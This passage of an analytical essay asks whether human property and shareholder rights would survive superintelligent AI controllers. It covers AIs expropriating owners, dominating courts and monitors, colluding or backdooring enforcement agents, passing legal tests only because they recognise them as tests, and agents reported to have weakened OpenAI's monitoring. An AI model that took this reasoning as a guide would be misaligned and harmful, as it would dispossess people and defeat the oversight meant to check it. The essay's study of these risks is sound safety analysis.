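Even if owners have a reason to pay the AI, they can offer only what it has not already taken and could not simply take. Enforcing the deal would also be hard, as it was for the farmer who paid a powerful mine to stop polluting. Paying in instalments would help if the next one were valuable enough to the AI and the AI could not seize the fund that paid for them.

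Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) raises a problem for both replies. He imagines asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77, which is about the same fraction of Arnault's $170 billion as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output. Arnault refuses. He also refuses to buy a biscuit for $77, even if he would get more than $77 worth of enjoyment from it, because he can buy the same biscuit for much less elsewhere. Humans who want to trade for their sunlight would have to offer an AI something that would take it more resources to get without them.

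### Losing value without losing title

A superintelligent AI may not need to take anything from human owners to displace them. Millidge compares these owners to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Landowners held most of the capital and dominated politics, and the new industries needed enormous investment, so they should have been in an excellent position. Yet within one or two centuries they were at best a minor force, even in countries where nobody confiscated their estates.

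Part of Millidge's explanation is that capital changed its form. Factories and railways were risky, but they earned far more than land, and industrialists who started with little overtook families who had owned counties. He expects AI to create new kinds of capital too, perhaps in computing power, AI systems or minds. Someone who keeps all the shares and land he owns today could therefore still miss nearly all of the growth.

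Millidge argues that people who follow the usual advice and buy index funds would miss most of the growth in an economic revolution, because these funds hold shares in all the large listed companies, while most of the growth goes to new firms. Trammell and Patel add that poorer people own the wrong assets. Among the poorer half of Americans, about half of all wealth is real estate. A cheap house does nothing to help produce robots or computers, and most of its value comes from an ageing building or from being near other people. Land away from other people costs far less, and the price of the median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

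Humans' share could shrink even if they invest well. In Millidge's account, some of the value of each round of growth goes to newcomers, who reinvest it. If 1% goes to newcomers each time, the original owners' share halves after 69 rounds. If half does, which he thinks is closer to the historical rate, the original owners hold less than 1% after seven rounds.

Trammell and Patel's argument suggests that the leak could close instead. New fortunes have gone largely to founders and early employees. If AIs do the founding, and people own the AIs, the new fortunes go to those people and their heirs. The disagreement is over whether the AIs keep any of what they create. They might divert it, but they could also keep it lawfully. *Dos Capital* argues that if the law lets AIs own property, they will end up with nearly all of it even if nobody takes what humans have, because the best investors will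 be AIs.

Human owners can lose most of their share of the economy without becoming poorer. If the economy doubles each round while their share halves, after seven rounds they have exactly as much as they started with, in an economy 128 times as large. Millidge thinks most people could live far better than they do now. But they would lose power long before they lost comfort, and they might later need that power to defend what they have left.

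Complicated rules could also deprive owners of income. Suppose the AI that runs the cement company splits it into hundreds of subsidiaries in dozens of countries. The outsiders' shares all carry over, but every month each holder must choose among new classes of share, under terms that run to millions of pages. Anyone who fails to choose gets the class with the lowest dividend. A judge could confirm that everyone received notice and that the company followed its charter.

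Human controllers already use milder versions of this, such as Southwest's 3% threshold for lawsuits. The outsiders in the cement company could hire their own AIs to read the terms, but they could check the advice only by asking another AI. They might also struggle to prove what they own. As Kulveit notes, a property right is often a row in a database that a state or a company runs, and an owner who cannot tell a genuine statement from a forged one has little evidence to give a court.

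### What the models leave out

People will build the AI controller, so its developers can try to shape its aims before it has any power. Minority shareholders never got to decide what a founder would want. If the developers succeed, human owners start from a much better position than the outsiders in any of the Russian companies, but if they fail, the owners lack several protections that shareholders have and that the models assume.

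Shareholders usually choose their risk. An investor who bought Russian oil shares in 1998 knew that the controllers stole, paid less for the shares because of it, and could have bought American government bonds instead. Humans as a whole will get no discount for accepting AI control of the economy. Many will not have agreed to it, and people who refuse to buy shares in AI-run companies will still depend on those companies for food and electricity.

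Minority shareholders also had other income. The Russian oil worker who lost his shares still had his wages, or at least a pension. A human owner whose labour is worth little may have no income except the dividend. The models don't reflect this difference, because in them losing the last dollar is no worse than losing the first.

Shareholders can also spread their risk. Suppose an investor divides his savings equally among 100 companies, and each founder has a 1% chance of stealing everything, independently of the others. He should expect to lose about 1% of his savings and will almost never lose more than 5%. If copies of one AI run all 100 companies, he might instead face a 1% chance that they steal all his savings. His average loss is the same, but he can no longer reduce his risk by buying shares in more companies.

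## Whether AIs would protect human property to secure their own

If copies of one AI ran every company, human owners would depend entirely on its aims. But if many AIs owned property, each would want the others to respect its property, and humans might benefit from a rule that AIs upheld for their own sake. The title of economist Robin Hanson's 2009 piece, *Prefer Law to Values*, sums up the hope that AIs could share a law with humans without sharing their values. Guive Assadi, who works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, makes the fullest case for this idea.

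### The fear of being next

Property in Alaska, excluding federal property, is worth roughly $1 trillion. Assadi asks why the other 49 states don't take it and share it out. They have enough votes to amend the constitution and strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Goodwill towards Alaskans is part of the reason, but Assadi thinks the main reason is that everyone else would wonder whose property was next, and would work and invest less.

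In the AXRP interview, Assadi applies this to a future in which AIs do all the work and humans live on rents and dividends. If stronger AIs rob humans for being useless, the weakest AIs have to consider that newer models will one day make them useless too. They would then live on savings managed by more capable AIs, much as a minority shareholder does. They therefore have a reason to want a rule that protects owners who no longer contribute.

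In Thompson's models, by contrast, only what humans produce protects them. Assadi's argument doesn't depend on humans producing anything, or on AIs liking humans or having an instinct for property. Assadi points out that hunter-gatherers expect a successful hunter to share his kill, and may ridicule, shun or even murder one who refuses. On this view, people in large societies respect property because it helps them coordinate, and AIs could have the same reason.

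Some AIs might be confident that they would never become obsolete, but they would still need others to work for them. Suppose humans' dividends are 5% of the economy's output and the weaker AIs' wages are 40%. If robbing the humans led the weaker AIs to demand 15% higher wages to cover the risk of being robbed themselves, the strongest AIs would gain 5% of output but pay an extra 6% in wages.

Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, objects that the strongest AIs could rob the weaker ones as well and run copies of themselves on the weaker AIs' computers. Assadi replies that the weaker AIs could wreck the computers first. Small, cheap models may also always be best for repetitive work, in which case the strongest AIs would have to rebuild them.

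Assadi's main historical evidence is Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks seized most land and factories and tried to abolish money. Industrial output fell by about 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, and Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people. A world war and a civil war caused some of this damage. The Bolsheviks also attacked nearly everyone's property at once, so the collapse is weak evidence of what happens when a government robs one group and reassures the rest.

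### How much fear is enough

Assadi gives no numbers for the fear, but a simple calculation shows how much of it the argument needs. Suppose an AI with wealth *w* can take *g* from humans, and doing so raises its chance of later losing everything by *p*. Robbery leaves it with an expected (1 − *p*) × (*w* + *g*). If it cares only about its expected wealth, it leaves the humans alone when

p > g / (w + g)

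| Who takes the humans' property | Humans' share of all wealth | Robbers' share beforehand | Extra risk of ruin that deters them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AIs, in proportion to their wealth | 10% | 90% | over 10% |
| All AIs, in proportion to their wealth | 1% | 99% | over 1% |
| One rich AI | 1% | 10% | over 9% |
| One poor AI | 1% | 0.1% | over 91% |

If all the AIs share what they take from humans, the smallest risk of ruin that would deter them equals the humans' share of total wealth. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property anyway, because they will earn more than humans and invest it. Humans would then be relatively poor but also safer, because a smaller risk would be enough to deter the AIs. In Yudkowsky's example, Bernard Arnault refuses to give away $77 of his $170 billion. By the calculation above, he would also refuse to steal $77 if doing so raised his chance of ruin by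 more than about one in two billion.

An AI that owned nothing would rob humans at any risk short of certain ruin, which is why Assadi wants AIs to own property. But the risk of setting a bad precedent might not deter even an AI that owned some property. The poor AI in the last row would multiply its wealth by eleven by robbing humans, so other AIs would have to stop it.

Assadi calls secure property a coordination game, in which each player wants to follow a rule as long as the others do, as drivers want to keep to the same side of the road. Theft does not naturally work this way, since each of Guriev and Sonin's two oligarchs gained by stealing even if the other did not. Property becomes a coordination game only when somebody punishes thieves. The AIs could punish thieves themselves, by force or by refusing to trade with them. Assadi's argument therefore still relies on enforcers, who would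 be other AIs. Human property would be secure only if those AIs punished theft from a human as they would theft from an AI.

Filan adds that the first robbery may make the next one easier. He imagines that each AI has a 0.5% chance of attempting one. If the AIs decide independently, the chance that at least one tries is 39% with 100 AIs and 92% with 500. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning, but answers that AIs might police one another because any one of them could undermine the whole system.

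### Giving AIs something to lose

Patel also wants AIs to have a stake in human law, but puts more weight on timing. At first humans will own nearly all the computers, factories and capital, and the early AIs will still struggle with physical work. AIs could try to build a separate economy in the desert, but they would grow faster by leasing car factories and buying power from humans. Patel expects AIs that stayed and traded to outcompete those that left, as long as the rules were not too burdensome. He notes that Americans with six-figure incomes pay about a fifth of their income to support the elderly. They might leave if the rate were 99%, and he thinks humans should not put AIs in that position.

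Retirees, however, can vote. A critic of Patel's essay objects that groups that lost all their economic power have rarely, if ever, kept their political power, citing the European aristocracy. AIs that resented supporting humans could argue in court and in public for changing the law, so they would not have to break it or emigrate.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) uses game theory to explain why AIs without rights would be dangerous. The two players are humans and AIs, and to attack means to disempower the other side permanently. Attacks by humans include shutting down or retraining an AI whose aims they dislike, which its owner may lawfully do today.

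| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the oligarchs' game. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000. Promising not to attack doesn't help, because there might be no court left to punish a side that broke its promise.

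Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AIs own property, sue and make ordinary contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. A court can enforce a bargain of that size, and in their example it gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 such trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have taken by attacking.

They leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more trades. That is true only for a patient AI. If an AI values each trade at a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series is worth 3 / (1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, the AI would have to value next year's income at more than 80% of this year's. With one trade a month, the figure rises to over 99%. The payoffs are only illustrative, but they show that the gains from trade must be frequent, and large compared with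 what an attack would seize.

Even when trade is possible, both sides attacking is also a stable outcome, because neither side wants to trade while the other attacks. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting rights early, while AIs are still too weak to be a threat. Humans would sacrifice something by giving up control over AIs they could still exploit, so AIs would have some reason to believe that humans meant to cooperate.

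Salib and Goldstein say their solution fails if an AI becomes strong enough to defeat humans with almost no losses or risk, or if human work loses its value to AIs. Human work could lose its value if AIs ran short of something people also need to live, such as energy. The AIs would then prefer to keep the energy and do the work themselves.

### Owners with nothing to sell

The loss of human labour's value is the failure that matters most to a minority shareholder. Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs might trade with humans for resources alone, but only until the resources had changed hands. After that, humans would have to offer labour, and a shareholder who lives on dividends offers none.

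Another part of their paper makes the idle owner's position look worse. They consider a law that would only forbid humans to delete AIs or alter their goals. They reject it as unreliable because whatever AIs gained from it, humans would lose, and AIs would expect humans to drop it when that became profitable. The same reasoning applies to dividends, with the two sides reversed. An AI gets nothing back for the money it pays an idle owner, so the owner should expect the payments to stop once the AI can safely stop them.

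The owner might still keep something if robbing him were destructive. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that either side had an even chance of winning. Each could expect 40%, so both would prefer any settlement that gave them more. If the AIs were certain to win, they could expect 80% and would rather leave humans anything up to 20% than fight. If the war would destroy only 1%, they would leave at most 1%. This protection depends on how much damage humans could do, and it shrinks as AIs get better at taking things intact.

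Assadi's proposal, unlike theirs, doesn't require AIs to keep hiring humans. The protection of owners who only collect income therefore depends almost entirely on whether AIs would see the robbery of humans as a threat to themselves.

### AIs with nobody to fear

A single AI that could do everything for itself would not need to protect human property to secure its own, because it would need no trading partners and no other AI would be strong enough to rob it. Assadi accepts that property rights would not protect humans in this case, but thinks it unlikely. It would probably take a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve their own software faster and faster. In January 2026, Assadi put the chance of such an explosion at 5–10%.

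The estimate depends on how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles. If it doubles more than once, each improvement brings the next one sooner. Assadi thinks recent AI research is about as likely as not to have passed that threshold. But that research also had a growing supply of chips and data, and an explosion would be too fast for anyone to build many more chips or gather much new data from the outside world. Assadi describes the measurements as extremely noisy, so the estimate is largely a matter of judgement. Even if AIs get property rights, Assadi puts the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at about 5–10%, largely because of this scenario, and guesses that it might be twice as high without those rights.

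AIs might also coordinate well enough to agree to rob humans and trust one another to go no further. Assadi doubts that different AIs would ever coordinate that well. Even fully rational parties can fail to reach a deal if they have secrets or cannot bind themselves to their promises. AIs might jointly build a "treaty bot", another AI that enforces their agreement, but one of them could hide a back door in it.

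Assadi adds that a large gap in sophistication does not usually lead to robbery. Amazon has software and legal structures that an ice cream vendor on a beach could not understand, yet it does not steal his ice cream. But Amazon operates under a state that could punish it for stealing. The example shows that a weak owner can be safe from a far more capable one when both answer to the same independent enforcer, but not that the vendor would be safe if Amazon ran the courts and the police.

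### A rule that leaves humans out

AIs could agree to respect each other's property but not humans'. The A AIs fear a rule against useless owners because they may become useless themselves, but a rule against human owners would not threaten them, since they will never become human. If AIs can design better institutions than people have, they can presumably design one that takes human property while reassuring every AI that its own is safe.

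Assadi answers that most ways of dividing the world into two camps, even natural ones, never lead to war. If AIs join human companies and institutions gradually, most disputes may have both humans and AIs on each side, and later disputes may set some AIs against others. The split between humans and AIs would become much more obvious if the law denied rights to every AI, because all AIs would share a grievance.

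The line between one group and another may also move, even if it looks secure at first. Assadi gives the example of Martin Niemöller, the German pastor associated with the lines about not speaking out for others. He supported Hitler at first and did not object to discrimination against Jews, but he turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, some of them in his own congregation. An AI might similarly wonder whether a rule against humans would later cover digital copies of human brains, then AIs trained to think like people, then AIs that did business with them.

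Shared ownership would help make human property harder to separate from AI property. Suppose AIs held 20 of the cement company's 100 shares alongside the human outsiders. Any dividend would go to both groups, and the controller could cut off the humans only by openly treating identical shares differently. Russians who owned shares in the same company as foreigners may have benefited in this way. But a controller could still drain a subsidiary in which only humans held shares.

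Filan challenges the argument by comparing it with how people treat animals. If fear of being next were a strong motive, people who expect much more capable AIs would stop killing pigs to set a better example. In his experience, people who work on AI risk are more often vegetarian than others, but most of them are not. Assadi replies that pigs do not follow a rule against killing either, so killing them breaks no mutual arrangement. He adds that most people have never considered how AIs might one day treat them. AIs, by contrast, will know that more capable AIs are coming. The comparison still suggests that an agent can understand the argument and accept some of it without changing its behavior.

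The United States drew such a boundary in the 1830s. Under President Andrew Jackson, it broke its treaties with the Cherokees and other tribes, took their land and sent them west to what is now Oklahoma. The Cherokees had adopted modern farming and a government modelled on the American one. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but the removal went ahead.

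Assadi thinks this was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because other tribes stopped trusting American promises and the wars against them became more costly. But those tribes could expect the same treatment, whereas a white landowner in Ohio had little reason to fear that the government would take his farm next. Robbing a group frightens people who think they resemble its members, so human owners are safe only if enough powerful AIs think they resemble human owners.

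### Taking part of human wealth

Critics who expect AIs to seize everything sometimes cite conquests by technologically advanced societies. Assadi replies that conquerors rarely took everything. The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and the rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands throughout British rule in India. According to one Mongol chronicle, the Mongols planned to kill the Chinese and turn the country into pasture, until the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax it instead.

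These conquerors mostly had a use for the people they spared. The Mongols wanted taxes from Chinese farmers, and Assadi explains that keeping the Aztec royals made Mexico easier to run. Human owners who did no work and had no followers could offer AIs neither tax revenue nor help governing.

Tasmania is the clearest case Assadi knows of in which taking everything was arguably rational. Rising seas cut the island off about 12,000 years ago, and its small population had lost many technologies by the time Europeans arrived. The Tasmanians lived in family bands and had no government that could sign a treaty. Settlers killed many of them, and the authorities moved most of the survivors to an island settlement, where nearly all of them died.

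Assadi attributes this outcome to the enormous gap in capability and the lack of a shared property system. The gap between AIs and humans may eventually be as large, but Assadi expects that by then both will have lived under the same property law for a long time. Human owners would then rely on law made when the gap was small to protect them after it had become very large.

Filan then asks about AIs that take only some of what humans own, and Assadi concedes much more. Before Jackson, President Thomas Jefferson had wanted the tribes to take up modern farming, which would need perhaps a tenth of their land. The government would offer them ploughs and training in exchange for the rest, with some coercion. Assadi considers this plan economically rational, though not necessarily just, and thinks the tribes might have ended up better off. On Assadi's account, then, a stronger party can rationally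 take most of a weaker one's property without destroying trust in property as a whole.

States also take part of some people's property without alarming everyone else. Britain's tax on inherited estates reached 80% for the largest fortunes in 1949, and the country still had mortgages, shares and private shops. AIs could tax idle human owners by majority vote and call it a reform. They could also issue themselves new shares, in amounts too small in any single year to look like the end of property rights. If this diluted humans' holdings by 2% a year, humans would have 36% of their original stake after 50 years and 13% after 100.

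Assadi replies that AIs will own most property anyway, so they will have little reason to fight humans for the rest. If conflict came, humans might get less than the law had promised but would still have something. Assadi expects wars and revolutions to continue, and some owners to lose their property in them, but regards this as very different from AIs killing everyone. This is a reasonable answer to someone who fears extinction, but it gives much less comfort to an investor who wants to know whether shares will keep paying dividends. Even a small remainder could support people well, though, if the economy grew enormously.

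### Strong and weak owners under one law

Assadi's argument relies heavily on humans and AIs sharing a property system. Strong and weak owners already share one in oligarchic economies, so those economies test the argument better than Tasmania does. Governments in such economies often protected favoured owners for years while weaker owners lost their property, as in Mexico under Díaz and in the former communist countries where firms bought influence over new laws.

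An oligarch who stripped a small shareholder might have reasoned that he could be next, and sometimes he was. But buying protection for his own property was cheaper than defending everybody's. The economists who expected Russia's new owners to demand honest courts made much the same prediction as Assadi, and it mostly failed. AIs might behave similarly. Each could guard its own computers, keep copies of itself in several places and form alliances with other strong AIs, rather than uphold a general rule.

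This evidence counts against the claim that fear for their own property leads strong owners to defend weak ones, but not against the claim that insecure property makes an economy poorer. Assadi could point out that oligarchic economies lost a lot of investment. But the firms that bought laws grew faster than the others, so the loss fell mostly on people who had no say. Much of it came from small owners who had stopped building businesses. If AIs already did all the work, robbing idle humans would not discourage any human effort that the AIs needed. The AIs would lose only the investment that other AIs withheld out of fear.

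Assadi could also answer that many oligarchs eventually lost their own property, and that AIs might foresee this better than they did and expect to exist for much longer. Suppose that helping to rob weak owners creates a 1% chance each year that someone stronger will rob the robber. A businessman who plans to retire abroad in 20 years runs an 18% risk of being robbed before he leaves. An AI that expects to exist for 500 years is almost certain to lose its property, so a small yearly risk could deter it even if the robbery would make it much richer. Patience made robbing idle owners more attractive in Thompson's condition, which left out the chance that the robber would lose everything later.

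An AI's long horizon helps protect humans only if the AI thinks that robbing them would put it in danger. If it expected other AIs to stop at robbing humans, it would see no added yearly risk to itself in doing the same. Even if some AIs robbed humans and lost their own property a century later, that would not compensate the humans. When the Russian state turned on Khodorkovsky, Yukos's small shareholders lost their investment along with him.

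## Whether enforcers can be built that a superintelligent AI does not dominate

A judge in the court model can protect an owner even when he has no fear for his own property, because he also puts a value, *V*, on ruling correctly. The owner wins if *V* exceeds the controller's advantage in power. Human judges' *V* ranged only from 0 to 10 in the earlier example, but a superintelligent AI's advantage might be in the hundreds.

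An owner facing such a controller would need a judge with a *V* far above the human range, or one so capable that the controller could hardly hurt it. Either judge would probably have to be an AI. Its *V* would depend largely on its training, and the model sets no upper limit on *V*.

But copies of one AI would all have the same *V*, unlike human judges. A controller that got a copy of an AI judge could test in advance how much pressure it would withstand. The table shows how often a wronged owner would win.

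| Gap in power | Human judges (V from 0 to 10) | Copies of an AI with a V of 9 | Copies of an AI with a V of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 9.5 | 5% | 0% | 100% |
| 40 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 60 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Human judges fail gradually as the controller gains power, so owners get some warning. The AI judges with a *V* of 9 protect every owner until the gap reaches 9, when they stop protecting any.

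The controller might use persuasion instead of threats, so an AI judge would also have to be hard to fool, and a judge much less capable than the controller might not be.

### AIs that refuse illegal orders

Training could also give the controller itself a reason to obey the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law should require such training for AI agents, at least in high-stakes work such as government. The paper defines an AI agent as a system that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. A law-following agent would serve its user loyally but refuse to break the law for them.

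O'Keefe and colleagues contrast it with an "AI henchman", which is equally loyal but obeys the law only when breaking it would leave its user worse off. The henchman resembles the "bad man" whom the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described in 1897, who cares about the law only because of what might happen to him. In the court model, the henchman's *V* is zero. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described the alternative: people who accept a rule as a guide to their own conduct, even where nobody would punish them for ignoring it. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether an AI can really hold such an attitude, but argue that developers can design it to behave as if it did.

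O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to work on AIs through their design, much as a speed bump slows cars without a policeman or a fine. Punishment may work poorly on AIs anyway. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI with aims its owner dislikes already expects its owner to shut it down, so threatening a further penalty adds little.

Earlier schemes for law-abiding machines mostly translated a few statutes into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because AIs can now read laws and reason about them. They would place legal duties directly on AIs without giving them rights or making them legal persons. Governments could fine people who deploy henchmen, keep henchmen off large computing systems, or demand proof that an agent obeys the law before it is used in a sensitive job.

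The proposal adds most where a controller depends on helpers. A president who wants to seize a company needs officials to sign the papers and police to enter the building, and some may refuse because they could go to prison. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a government staffed by henchmen would lose this check. A superintelligent controller would also escape it, since it could use copies of itself as accountants, lawyers and guards. If those copies obeyed the law, a theft could fail because any one of them refused to help.

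An AI that obeys the law still has to rely on someone's interpretation of it. At the Yukos subsidiaries, a judge disqualified the outside shareholders before guards turned them away, and a law-following guard who saw that ruling might have turned them away too. A dominant controller could also have the law changed, as controllers did in Delaware, and every law-following AI in the economy would then apply the new version. Law-following AIs would make it harder for a controller to break the law, but the controller would gain more from influencing lawmakers.

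It also matters which laws the AI follows. O'Keefe and colleagues care most about the core of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law. They are less sure about specialised areas or private business, and might let an agent take some legal risks. An AI that followed only the core laws would refuse to empty the cement company's bank account, but it might approve the trucking contract.

O'Keefe and colleagues, who propose law-following AI, acknowledge that AIs will not follow the law by default. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the proposal critically, including whether developers have the technical means to carry it out. An AI could obey the law throughout its tests because it recognised them as tests. More than thirty scholars restated the idea in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) and called such AI only "plausibly desirable".

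*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes drawing on legal principles and methods as well as obedience to rules. This might help against a controller that stays within the letter of the law, such as one that overwhelms shareholders with millions of pages of terms. But principles need more interpretation than rules, which gives a persuasive controller more to argue about.

### Who guards the guardians

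A government that required law-following AIs would need inspectors to test them, and somebody would have to make sure that the controller had not dominated the inspectors. *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz 2007) takes up the Roman poet Juvenal's question of who will guard the guards. Leonid Hurwicz gave this lecture on receiving a Nobel prize for his work on mechanism design, the study of how to write rules under which self-interested people produce a desired result.

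Hurwicz considers players who can break the rules, while economists often assume they can't. He says that enforcement succeeds when illegal moves are less attractive than legal ones, and making them less attractive usually takes a guard. If every guard needed another guard, enforcement would take infinitely many, but Hurwicz thinks the chain can end in several ways.

It can end with an "intervenor", his word for someone who will not act corruptly and has enough power or prestige to discourage corruption in others. He thinks such people exist but are rare, and that well-run societies try to make them judges. A law-following AI would be an artificial intervenor. People can choose a human judge after watching her for thirty years among colleagues about as clever as she is, but with a superintelligent AI they would have to recognise honesty in something that could imitate it perfectly.

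Self-interest can also end the chain. In one of Hurwicz's examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a percentage up to their supervisors, who passed some of it to their own supervisors. Higher judicial officials then set up a sting and had the culprits arrested, which helped the officials' careers. The officials didn't have to be unusually honest, but they had to gain more from exposing the bribes than from sharing them. If the controller had decided who got promoted, they would have had the opposite incentive.

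### AIs that watch each other

Hurwicz also imagines three guards in a circle. The first watches the treasure and the third guard, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. They need no fourth guard if watching a guard is enough to keep him honest.

Three AIs from different developers could form such a circle. Each might be capable enough to understand what the others were doing, even if human inspectors were not.

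The three guards might decide to share the treasure instead. If it is worth 90 points, each gets 30, so a guard will expose the other two only for a reward of more than 30. With 30 guards, each share is worth 3 points, and a reward of 4 is enough to break up the conspiracy. More guards therefore make the treasure safer, but someone outside the group has to pay the reward. The guards also have to believe that this person will still be able to pay after they have had the chance to steal everything.

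The enforcers must also make their decisions separately. Suppose that five AIs monitor a company and each has a 10% chance of missing a theft. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it once in 100,000 times. If they are copies that make the same mistakes, all five will miss it once in ten times. If one developer trained all five, a dominant controller might only have to influence that developer. AIs may also interfere with the monitoring system. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened its monitoring.

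A rival that stops the controller may not do so to help the owners, as Yukos's small shareholders found when the Russian state turned on Khodorkovsky. An AI that stopped the controller from draining the cement company might take the company for itself, unless it also wanted the outside shareholders to get their money.

Each owner could instead have a personal AI that loyally represented their interests. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* accepts that this would help a little, but objects that states and corporations also pursue goals. In its illustration, individual people have 60% of the world's agency, corporations 20% and states 20%. Suppose that personal AIs double what people can do, while corporations and states, which have far more computers, increase what they can do tenfold. People's share then falls from 60% to 23%, even though each person has a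 loyal and capable representative.

### Assets that owners hold themselves

Some enforcement needs no guard, so there is nobody to bribe. Hurwicz mentions devices that slash the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit, and a custom among some tribes in Washington state of leaving a wrongdoer without a boat on an island too far out to swim ashore.

Owners could get some of this advantage by holding a physical asset instead of a claim on a company's profit. Suppose the cement company's 70 outsiders give up their shares and jointly own the quarry that supplies its limestone. They lease it to the founder for $7 million a year, with rent due monthly in advance, and lock the gate if she doesn't pay.

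She can no longer hurt the outsiders with the trucking contract, because the rent doesn't depend on her profit. She can't dilute them either, because she can't create another quarry the way she could issue new shares. When they held shares, they needed a judge to get money that she already had, but now that they have the quarry, she needs somebody's help to take it from them. As with the farmer's right to stop the mine's pollution, no court has to work out how much anyone owes.

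The outsiders are then protected only as long as the gate keeps the controller out. A controller who dominates the police can break the lock, and a human-designed lock might not delay a superintelligent AI for long. The AI could also persuade the outsiders to sell, or make cement without their limestone. If AIs run the quarry for them, the outsiders again depend on a manager they can't control.

Fixed rent also gives them no part of the company's growth. They could ask for a percentage of its profits, but the founder could hide the profits, so they would need someone to check her accounts. Direct ownership works best for things people use themselves, such as a house, some farmland and enough solar panels to power both. Owning these might let them live decently after their shares became worthless, though it would not make them rich.

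### Why a state would go on protecting owners

In a democracy, Hurwicz puts voters at the top of the chain of enforcers. They benefit from honest enforcement, and they can vote out supervisors who tolerate corruption. This requires free elections, a public angry enough to use them, and officials who leave office when they lose.

People might keep their votes and still lose much of this power. In 2025 the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and several co-authors argued that AI could bring about "gradual disempowerment", a permanent loss of human influence that could happen without a sudden leap in AI capabilities. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, accepts the argument and summarises the part about states: governments respond to citizens because human activity drives the economy, and if AIs drive it instead, governments will raise most of their money from AI capital and have less reason to look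 after people. The paper compares such governments to states that live on oil revenue and depend little on their citizens' labour.

A state's dependence on companies for revenue threatens the court that would hear a minority shareholder's case. Delaware gave way to companies that bring in only about a third of its budget. A government that raised 90% of its revenue from AI-run companies would be even easier to threaten, and its human citizens could not go on strike or withhold much tax.

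*Position* therefore urges governments to tax tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models process) before they lose the incentive. Acting early is sensible because the law would take effect while voters still had economic power. But a later legislature could repeal the tax, and a successful tax would also make the government more dependent on the companies that paid it.

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* doubts that the link between taxation and representation is so important, though it is pessimistic about the wider problem and argues that preventing it would take coordination on an unprecedented scale. Governments protect many retired people who receive more than they pay, which gives this doubt some support. But retired people live among workers who expect to retire and would object if the state robbed pensioners, and no government has yet had to decide how to treat an entirely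 retired population.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AIs would be bad. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so an AI with the aims people intended might make better decisions and even give them more effective control over what happens. This argument has some force for court rulings, because such an AI would be a great improvement for a small shareholder in a country whose judges follow powerful interests. But the argument assumes that somebody has already trained the AI well, and the owner's safety depends on who trained it.

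### Who decides what the AI values

Shareholders of an AI developer have a formal but indirect say in the AI's values. They elect the directors, who appoint a chief executive, who chooses the people who write the AI's rules and train it. But shareholders normally vote only once a year, and on directors rather than on training. If AIs were improving very quickly, the staff might settle the values of the most important one between two annual meetings, and whatever property rights survived would then depend on what a few executives had wanted.

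Most human owners would have even less influence than this. The cement company's outside shareholders can vote on who runs it, but the AI that runs it comes from a developer in which they may own no shares.

An optimist could answer that directors and large shareholders want to stay powerful, and that each will fight to do so even without a common plan. This makes it more likely that some people will keep control over AIs. It does little for everyone else, because the cement founder is also a shareholder who wants to stay powerful, and the outside shareholders are harmed when she succeeds.

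In November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued in public over how much authority people should hand to AIs. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but that people should keep control of many others even if AI would decide better. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

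As Mills describes it, Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* suggests one possible economy in which superintelligent AIs distribute resources based on what they think it makes sense to reward in people, perhaps using standards derived from human values. A shareholder's income would then depend on the AIs' opinion of him, and his shares might not affect it.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI work at Meta, rejected any handover of society to AI. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without substantially changing what they build. Axios,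 which had published Mills's report, stood by it.

In these statements, all three leaders want people to keep the final say, but none explains how people would keep it against an AI that could outwit them. Dean Ball, who runs OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, told Mills that many people concerned with AI safety expect a handover, whether or not they welcome it. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball 2026) opens with James Madison's doubt that "parchment barriers" can hold back power. Russia's self-enforcing company law was such a barrier.

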